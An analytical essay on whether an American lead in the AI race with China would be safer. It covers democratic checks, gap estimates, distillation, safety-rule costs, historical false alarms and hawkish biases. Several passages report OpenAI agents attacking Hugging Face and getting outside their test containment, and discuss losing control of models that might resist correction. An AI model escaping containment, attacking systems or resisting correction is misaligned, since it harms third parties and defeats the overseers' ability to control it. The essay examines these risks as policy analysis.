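He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat because it combines strong AI developers with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most and have no say in what their government does. He says the Party exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, so the harm could spread beyond China.

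This argument holds even if American leaders are not especially kind, as long as an American government would find it harder than China's to abuse AI on the same scale, or Americans could more easily stop the abuse. On present evidence, both are true. The Chinese government's record of repression is much worse, and its citizens have far fewer ways to challenge it.

But an American victory might not help the people with the most to fear, such as Uyghurs. Police in Xinjiang did not need frontier AI to monitor them, and a Chinese government that came second would still have more powerful models than it has today. Amodei himself warns that if several powers had advanced AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people. Uyghurs would see little benefit unless America used its lead to change how China governs or to deny China the technology altogether. The values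 premise is easier to defend when applied to people outside China whom Beijing could dominate if it won.

### How AI could remove democratic checks

If AI replaced the soldiers and police officers who carry out repression, democracies would also lose a safeguard, because some of those people refuse monstrous orders. Today, a president who wanted to jail the opposition would need thousands of people to cooperate, but might need only a handful if AI systems did the surveillance and controlled the weapons.

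Amodei puts democracies with strong AI industries second on his list of threats for this reason. He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs for protection but which can also attack it. He notes that some democracies are already losing some of the safeguards that keep their armies and intelligence agencies from acting against their own people.

Existing law may also permit government actions that only AI makes dangerous. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution restricts searches, but Amodei thinks it would probably let the government record every conversation in public. Until now, nobody could have listened to that many recordings. AI could transcribe them all, compare what people said in different places and estimate how loyal each citizen was. Courts might eventually rule against such a programme, but a government that knew who its opponents were could do a lot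 of damage before then.

An earlier surveillance programme shows that democratic checks can be strong but slow. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Journalists revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled it unlawful, and Congress ended it. A comparable public correction is unlikely in China. But the American programme had lasted more than a decade, and a government with superintelligence might need far less time to make itself impossible to remove.

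Amodei would have democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely ban them from using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and he supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. For autonomous weapons, he wants oversight from branches of government other than the executive, so that one person or a small group cannot control a drone army alone. These limits are sensible, but most are only proposals. Anyone who relies on them to argue for an American victory has to consider whether the government would adopt them before it had the technology, since it could ignore them more easily afterwards.

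### What foreigners would get

If one country won the AI race, most people affected by its decisions would not be its citizens. A Brazilian cannot vote in an American election, and American constitutional rights give her little protection in Brazil. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. American courts could therefore do much less to stop a president from spying on Brazilians than from spying on Americans.

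Amodei's absolute limits have the same gap, since they concern what a democracy does to its own people. He considers some of the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and to use AI to win what he calls the information war. A person in an autocratic country might welcome that help against her rulers, but she might also wonder who would stop a foreign AI system from manipulating her once they were gone.

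Foreigners still have some reasons to prefer an American victory. An American government needs allies, and if Amodei's coalition of democracies shared control of the technology, citizens of the other members would have some influence through their own governments. Amodei also calls for an international taboo on AI-enabled repression, and would treat the worst cases as crimes against humanity. An American government that accepted such rules would be safer for foreigners than one that obeyed only its own constitution. Trump's rejection of global control over AI makes his administration less likely to accept them.

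Elections also restrain a government only on issues voters care about. Many Americans will punish a president for spying on them, but fewer will for spying in Brazil. Supporting the values premise from a Brazilian's point of view would require comparing how the United States and China treat other countries, and their domestic institutions are only indirect evidence of that.

### Whether the institutions would last

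If superintelligence gave a country a permanent advantage, the government that first gained that advantage would matter less than the governments that later inherited it. An American who trusts today's institutions with it would also be trusting the institutions of 2050 and 2080.

Even a small yearly risk becomes large over such periods. If a democracy has a constant 1 per cent chance of collapsing into dictatorship each year, the chance that it collapses within 30 years is about 26 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 45 per cent. These rates are invented, and AI could raise the real risk by making a coup easier or lower it by helping to expose one.

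Supporters of an American victory can rightly reply that a democracy that might collapse is still better than a dictatorship that already exists, and that dictatorships with AI police would probably have little chance of becoming democracies. But if the United States had a permanent advantage, its collapse into dictatorship would be much worse for everyone, because the new dictator would inherit that advantage. Rendall and his colleagues' worry about dictators inside the United States is therefore a reason to limit any winner's power, but not a reason to think a Chinese victory would be just as good.

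### The companies in between

If the United States won the AI race, a private company would probably control the technology first, although talk of an American or Chinese victory assumes that the winning government would. Amodei, who heads an AI company, also lists such companies as a threat and admits that this is awkward for him. They run large data centres, know the most about using frontier models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He warns that they might use their products to brainwash those users.

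Amodei ranks AI companies below governments as a risk because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal. But he thinks ordinary corporate governance, which mainly protects shareholders, is unlikely to be good enough for companies this powerful. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. The White House accord has nothing as specific on these dangers. Its board committees oversee safety controls on the models, but a company's leaders could maintain those controls and still use the models to gain political power.

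Close ties between a company and its government carry a different risk. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and that the data company Palantir has helped put Anthropic's Claude models on classified government networks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Palantir to track down migrants. The Decoder concludes that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home, although it accepts that this work does not fundamentally contradict his limits. The evidence is indirect, since it does not show that immigration officers used Claude, but it illustrates how a model sold for national defence could end up close to domestic enforcement without anyone deciding to build a surveillance state.

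The Chinese government's position is even more complicated because it makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them, buys from them, and regulates them. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the resulting tensions. A Chinese company would find it much harder than an American one to refuse a government request. American companies can also take the government to court, and these options protect against government abuse as long as companies use them.

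American technology can also end up outside American control. Amodei's list includes undemocratic countries that host large data centres. Companies from democracies are building some of these centres. He worries less about these countries because they don't develop frontier models. Even so, one of them could seize a data centre and run the models inside it, which could give a dictator a great deal of AI power even if an American company had won the race.

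### Why good values do not make an uncontrolled system safe

These differences between governments matter only if someone can control the AI system. A government's values affect what it tries to do with AI, but whether the AI does it depends on alignment. If a model pursues some other goal and its developers cannot stop it, elections and courts that restrain the government will not restrain the model, because the government does not control it.

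OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a country with elections, courts and a free press. Those institutions helped people find out what had happened and demand changes afterwards, but they did not keep the agents inside the test. The agents attacked because of how OpenAI had trained and contained them, and agents trained and contained the same way in Shanghai might well have done the same.

The values premise therefore matters only if the winner stays in control. If each side had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the difference between their governments would matter in nine cases out of ten, but that would fall to one in ten if the chance were 90 per cent.

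Democratic institutions can improve control indirectly. Whistleblowers can warn the public about a reckless company, and legislators can then force it to test its models. This is a reason to expect a lower risk of catastrophe from American developers, and it belongs in the estimate of h. It shouldn't also increase the estimated harm from a safe Chinese victory, because that would count the same advantage twice.

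As alignment improves, it matters more which government controls the AI. A perfectly obedient system would carry out a dictator's orders as reliably as a doctor's, and would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Developers could train a model to reject unlawful orders, but they would then have to trust its judgement about what is lawful, and a mistaken model might resist people trying to correct it. A country that wants both safety and freedom has to control both its AI and the people who give it orders.

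## Estimating what a rival would do if the home side slowed down

The first two premises are predictions that someone will build dangerous AI whatever the home side does, and that the rival is more likely to build it first if the home side slows down. For an American, testing them means asking whether China is trying to build superintelligence, whether it could get there before the United States, and how much a particular safety measure would shorten the American lead. These questions can have different answers, since China might want superintelligence but lack the chips to build it first, or might overtake the United States during a long enough pause even if it has no plan to build superintelligence now.

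### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argues that the story of an AI race comes mostly from the United States. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the belief that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that a lasting advantage of this kind may become possible at some point.

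Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is in the race. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he argues that Beijing puts long-term development first and that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, describes how the story of a race spread. Technology companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and the investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. These companies may benefit from the story, but it could still be true.

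Chinese policy mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said that China's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative focus on putting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but its *Two Loops* (2026) describes a similar Chinese strategy, in which cheap open models help manufacturers use AI widely.

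Beijing has also passed up a chance to go faster. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, to China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect the Chinese chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would rule the world, would probably have let its companies buy the chips.

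The companies are more ambitious. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the launch of ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet, and that in 2024 he worried China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House, but a Chinese outlet said he thought copying would make it hard to surpass the Americans. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Chinese developers also say their models are already speeding up their research. Such a speedup is an early form of the feedback that believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect.

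The Chinese government seems to be moving the same way. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds hints of a greater push for AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found military-affiliated researchers publishing methods for copying American models without detection. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) said that China's leading AI developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That may still be true of the companies, but it understates the army's interest.

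Most likely, several Chinese companies want AGI, while their government wants useful AI and has not committed itself to a race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This only slightly weakens the first premise, because a company can build dangerous AI without aiming at superintelligence. A developer that only wants to sell a better coding agent will also end up with a model that is better at hacking. The same evidence casts more doubt on the idea that the rival is already going as fast as it can, since a government that has not yet made superintelligence a priority could still speed up or agree to limits.

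### How far behind is China?

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The better-us-than-them argument depends more on how long China will need to reach the current American level, which has to be forecast. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would match the then-current American frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

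Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index and compares release dates. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

Researchers disagree more about the trend. CAISI says the gap is growing, but The Decoder points to an independent index on which it has stayed fairly steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the gap had shrunk, with leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, raised his estimate of the American lead. He put it at three to six months in Fox Business' *China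 closes gap in AI model development*, published in August 2025, and at six to nine months the following June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The choice of test explains some of this. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Chinese developers may be training for the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. American companies also often keep their best models to themselves for months, so release dates understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds two months to the lead to account for this.

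The gap may have grown since the summer. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months, after Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies made their models harder to copy. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026, but a single figure would be too precise.

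The gap in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, ChinaTalk reports. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the United States' total at nine times China's. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That figure is higher because it covers only new production, and China gets most of its computing power from American chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent.

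The Institute for Progress then uses the past relationship between computing power and capability to convert its ratio into time. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. The measured gap is only about half the calculated lead, so something else must be helping Chinese developers keep up.

### How a follower keeps pace

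The institute thinks distillation makes up the missing six and a half months, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, frontier developers now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. A developer that uses distillation trains on the finished model's answers, so it can skip many of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

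A follower also saves money in other ways, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist sheltering from the wind behind the leader. Training data and practice environments that are expensive when new may cost a tenth as much a few months later. The follower can also learn which ideas worked, partly through gossip among researchers. Epoch AI thinks learning from others' ideas helps only modestly, because American companies can copy Chinese ideas too, and because a training run might take three months even after a follower knows exactly what to do. It accepts that distillation could reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

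If much of China's speed comes from following American companies, an American slowdown would give Chinese developers less to follow. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison understates what Chinese companies could do without American ones, because they also have excellent researchers and chips of their own. If American companies stopped for long enough, Chinese companies could carry on alone.

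American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, perhaps towards 13 months. But Chinese developers would then depend less on new American models, so each month of an American slowdown would shrink that lead by more than it would today.

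### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose an American company would have finished and released a new model on 1 January 2027, and Chinese developers, who are seven months behind, would have matched it on 1 August. The American company stops work for three months to make the model safer and releases it on 1 April instead.

If the Chinese developers don't depend on American models, they still reach that level on 1 August, and the American lead falls from seven months to four, one month for each month of delay. If they need to copy from the new model, they can't start until April and they match it on 1 November, so the lead is still seven months.

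Even a follower that depends on the leader can be held back only for a limited time. By the Institute for Progress's figures, Chinese developers could reach the same level without copying by 1 February 2028, about 13 months after the original date. An American delay of more than six months would therefore start to reduce the lead under the second assumption too. The gap would also narrow for a while under both assumptions, because Chinese developers would still be learning from models that American companies had already released. Seeing China catch up during an American pause would therefore not show which assumption was right.

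The break-even test depends heavily on these answers. Suppose each lost month of lead lowers America's chance of being first by 3 percentage points, another invented figure. With an independent follower, a three-month delay lowers that chance from 70 to 61 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe with the delay is 10 per cent when America wins and 15 per cent when China wins, and a safe Chinese victory would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile only if skipping it would add more than 2.1 points to both risks. For someone who cares only about catastrophe, the threshold is just under half a point. With a dependent follower, any reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay.

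If American developers slowed down, the effect on their lead over China would depend on what they stopped doing. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting their computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for testing would probably preserve the lead, because American research would continue while Chinese developers waited for something new to copy.

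### What safety rules would cost

The laws that American companies complain about would slow them far less than a three-month halt. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the laws' cost from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put METR's budget at $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and estimated that a company might spend $25 million to do the same work itself. Training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost.

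People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for measures that safety advocates might request next, such as outside audits and devices that verify chips' locations. With 2 per cent of its budget spent this way, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

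If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, that loss comes to about three days. If Alexander's total were five times too low, so that the rules added 10 per cent, the loss would be about two weeks. By contrast, he says, proposals to sell China more advanced chips could cut America's computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. On the same conversion, America would lose more than seven months. Sacks argued that every month counts, but also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

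Alexander's estimate works well for rules about disclosure and testing, but badly for anything that makes a company wait. A law that requires six weeks of outside testing before release delays the release by six weeks, however cheap the tests are. He also wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Serious safety work may now involve much longer interruptions than he had in mind.

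Parrack's article for the research group Forethought, published on 29 October 2026, examines a bigger slowdown. He uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, while people continue to use existing models. He assumes this would be good for safety and asks whether its other consequences would be acceptable for America.

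He first argues that pacing might not slow companies down much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could wipe out a lead overnight by stealing a model.

He mainly argues that America's real advantage is computing power, and that a lead of a few months in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once AI does much of the work. America could use some of its lead for safety work and then speed up again. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many of them. If China used half its computing power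 for research and America used the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else. If four American companies each used that amount, instead of one, America would have 14 times as much left.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America could not. This is a serious problem for his argument, because America's nine-to-one advantage is divided among competing companies. If Beijing combined four companies that each had as much computing power as the Chinese company in his comparison, the project would have slightly more than the leading American company. He also considers what would happen if export controls, the main reason for the gap, failed. A government that slowed its developers while selling China the chips would give up both its developers' speed and its advantage in computing power.

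Parrack's remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap differ by several months, so a government that tried to keep a lead of only two or three months could fall behind without noticing. Having nine times as many AI workers would be a good defence against a rival that was slightly ahead, but a much worse one if a small research lead could quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage. People who believe this could happen will find his plan too risky, though they also have more reason to fear losing control of the AI that America builds.

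### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice before built enormously dangerous weapons partly because they thought a rival was ahead or soon would be.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and did start a uranium programme. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time for the war and handed most of it to civilian researchers. The same year, the United States launched the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people.

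In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

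The missile gap began with the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Over the next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then showed very few missile sites, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers. The real number was probably about four, while the United States already had several dozen missiles. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles.

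The Americans overestimated the German bomb program and the Soviet missile program for different reasons. Germany had tried to build a bomb but lowered its ambitions, and the Americans did not find out for more than two years. The Soviets did want long-range missiles, but analysts had estimated how many they could build with an all-out effort, and politicians treated that number as a forecast. Anyone who cites China's talent and spending as proof that it is racing to superintelligence may also be confusing what a rival could do with what it will do. American analysts do have better evidence about China's abilities than they had about Soviet missiles, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models.

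We can't use these cases to estimate how often such fears are wrong, because people remember them for their false fears and terrible weapons. A base rate would require a list of similar beliefs about rivals, chosen without regard to how they turned out. That list would also include underestimates of rivals. For example, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

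## Checking the belief for self-interest and national bias

Americans misjudged the German bomb and the Soviet missile force partly because they lacked information. Even with good information, people can misjudge a rival out of loyalty to their own country or because they profit from the conclusion. Neither motive makes the better-us-than-them argument false, but people who know which way they are likely to err can correct for it.

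### How Americans and Soviets saw each other

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with strangers. He reported in 1961 that they described America much as Americans described the Soviet Union, a pattern he called a mirror image. Each side saw the other as an untrustworthy aggressor whose government deceived its own people.

Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) includes a story about some American schoolchildren who wanted to know why the Soviets had trees along their roads. One child suggested that the trees hid what was going on beyond the road, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. The children thought American roads had trees for shade and to keep the dust down.

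Bronfenbrenner's evidence was informal. He had no random sample or fixed questions, and Soviet citizens may have been careful about what they told a foreigner. Oskamp and Hartry (1968) used a more systematic method in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*. They asked 320 American college freshmen about 50 actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently taken. The students almost always rated the American action favourably and were usually much harsher about the identical Soviet one.

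Some of that difference may have been reasonable, since the same action can mean different things coming from a dictatorship than from a democracy. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baroch (1982) warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that the Soviet Union was basically like America. He thought unrealistic hopes that the two systems would converge had already harmed American policy.

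A later study, *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992), helps separate national bias from fair judgement by comparing American and French-Canadian students' answers to parallel questionnaires. Both groups judged the Soviet Union more harshly than the United States for similar actions, but the Americans had the stronger double standard. The extra American harshness looks like national bias. The harshness both groups shared is harder to interpret, because Canada was an American ally and the Soviet actions may really have been worse.

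All these people were judging foreign policy, and most were students. An engineer comparing jailbreak results has much better data. But readers have to interpret much of the evidence about AI developers, such as a missing safety report or a broken promise, and a double standard could easily affect those judgements.

### Who is the safer driver?

Most people also think they are better than their peers. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, American and Swedish students compared their driving with that of the other students in their group. About 88 per cent of the Americans and 77 per cent of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half.

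Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. They call this a statistical impossibility, which is not quite right, because a few terrible teachers could pull the average below almost everyone else. Svenson's result avoids this problem because only half of a group can be in its safer half.

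This bias applies most directly to people who work at AI companies and judge how careful their own employer is. An American official rating OpenAI is judging someone else, though national loyalty may have a similar effect. Expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment in which professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students. Culture may matter more than expertise. Another study they cite found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese people than among Canadians, so Americans and Chinese may overrate themselves to different degrees.

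Drivers can overrate their own safety for years because serious accidents are rare. AI developers have even less to learn from, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and lost control of it.

A modest bias could be enough to make domestic developers look safer. Suppose developers in both countries have a 12.5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. An American who puts the home risk 2.5 points too low and the Chinese risk 2.5 points too high gets 10 and 15 per cent, the figures in the earlier worked example. To someone who cares only about catastrophe, those figures seem to justify racing if it adds less than 0.75 points of risk, when the true risks justify no increase. A Chinese analyst with the same bias towards China would reach the same conclusion about Chinese developers.

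The case from government values is more robust. If a safe rival victory would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, correcting the two risk estimates lowers the break-even figure only from 3.4 points to 2.7. But people can also exaggerate how bad a rival victory would be. If it would be only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the figure falls to 1.3 points.

### Biases that favour hawks

Kahneman, a psychologist, and Renshon, a political scientist, reviewed seven known biases and asked how each would affect a leader in a conflict. They found that almost all of the biases make a hawkish adviser more persuasive than the evidence warrants. By "hawkish" they mean inclined towards suspicion and aggression rather than trust and concessions.

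The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when the experimenters said they had assigned the writers a side, readers tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written.

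People reverse this habit when someone they distrust behaves well. A researcher who interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria found that they attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. People who reason this way take a rival's bad behaviour as confirmation of what they already believe and give it little credit for behaving well.

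The same thing can happen with AI companies. An American may think that competition forced Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but that DeepSeek publishes little because it is careless. When a Chinese company does take precautions, the same person may credit Chinese regulators. The Future of Life Institute attributed the Chinese companies' scores mostly to regulation, and it may be right. But the explanation is fair only if reviewers also ask how much of an American company's good behaviour comes from lawsuits, state laws and bad publicity.

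Another bias, pseudo-certainty, affects how people think about a race. Kahneman and an earlier collaborator offered people a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage. Players had to choose in advance between a sure $30 in that stage and an 80 per cent chance of $45. About 74 per cent chose the $30. When the researchers presented the same odds as a single choice between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent chose the $45. In the two-stage version, people had treated the $30 as certain and ignored the 75 per cent chance of never reaching it.

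People can easily answer yes to "If China races, wouldn't we want to be ahead?" without considering whether China will race or whether American policy affects that. Kahneman and Renshon describe the same mistake among Israeli hawks who opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war. The hawks gave too little weight to the chance that returning it would prevent a war.

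Thinking harder about a rival may not reduce bias against it. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. That is worrying for national security analysts, whose job involves thinking about a rival's motives.

Committees may not help either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examines how several of these biases work in small groups. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

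Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from experiments unrelated to international conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They add that European politicians in the 1930s should have blamed Hitler's character more and Germany's circumstances less. The number of biases also doesn't show how large their effect is. Even if all seven push an AI analyst towards racing, together they could shift an estimate of risk by half a point or by 20 points.

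### How companies have used the China argument

Many of the people who warn most forcefully about China also stand to gain from those warnings. Transformer's article on how the idea of a race spread quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Companies were using the argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. He still makes the argument, and Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay in which he calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

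In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Developers gained from the veto, but the China argument may not have been decisive, since Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. The next year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China and argued against what it called a patchwork of state laws.

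OpenAI's submission on President Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. Whether American companies must pay copyright holders for training data has very little to do with whether Chinese companies build safe AI.

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". China published a national AI plan that year, but it was not a crash programme to build AGI.

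Palantir and the data company Scale AI, both defence contractors, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. Investors have gained too. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy companies, chips and data centres that he had said America would need.

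AI and chip companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic says America will stay ahead by denying China chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them is wrong about what would help America, and each recommends the policy that suits its business.

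Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million and funded think tanks that helped shape export controls under President Biden.

The record shows that an interested party's word is weak evidence, not that the claims are false. Palantir would profit from a Chinese military threat whether the threat was real or imaginary. Suppose a company would warn about China with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it weren't. Someone who initially thought the danger was as likely as not should be only about 53 per cent sure of it after hearing the warning. The company's data may still be very useful if someone else can check it.

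A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower AI development is more persuasive than his company's call for tighter limits on its rivals, although even a slowdown can benefit a company that is already ahead.

### The same argument between companies

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, whose founders had worried about AI risk from the start. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. By 2017, in his meeting with the intelligence officials, Altman was making much the same argument about China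 instead of Google.

Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI then applied the argument to OpenAI itself. Alarmed by the company's pace, they left and founded Anthropic in 2021, reasoning that if powerful AI was coming regardless, developers who cared about safety should be at the frontier. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative.

The Future of Life Institute's scores give these founders mixed support. In the summer of 2026, its reviewers rated OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Anthropic above OpenAI, but xAI far below all three. Two successes in three attempts are too few to generalise from, and the scores partly measure how much a company publishes. Still, xAI's score shows that a company founded in the name of safety may not be careful.

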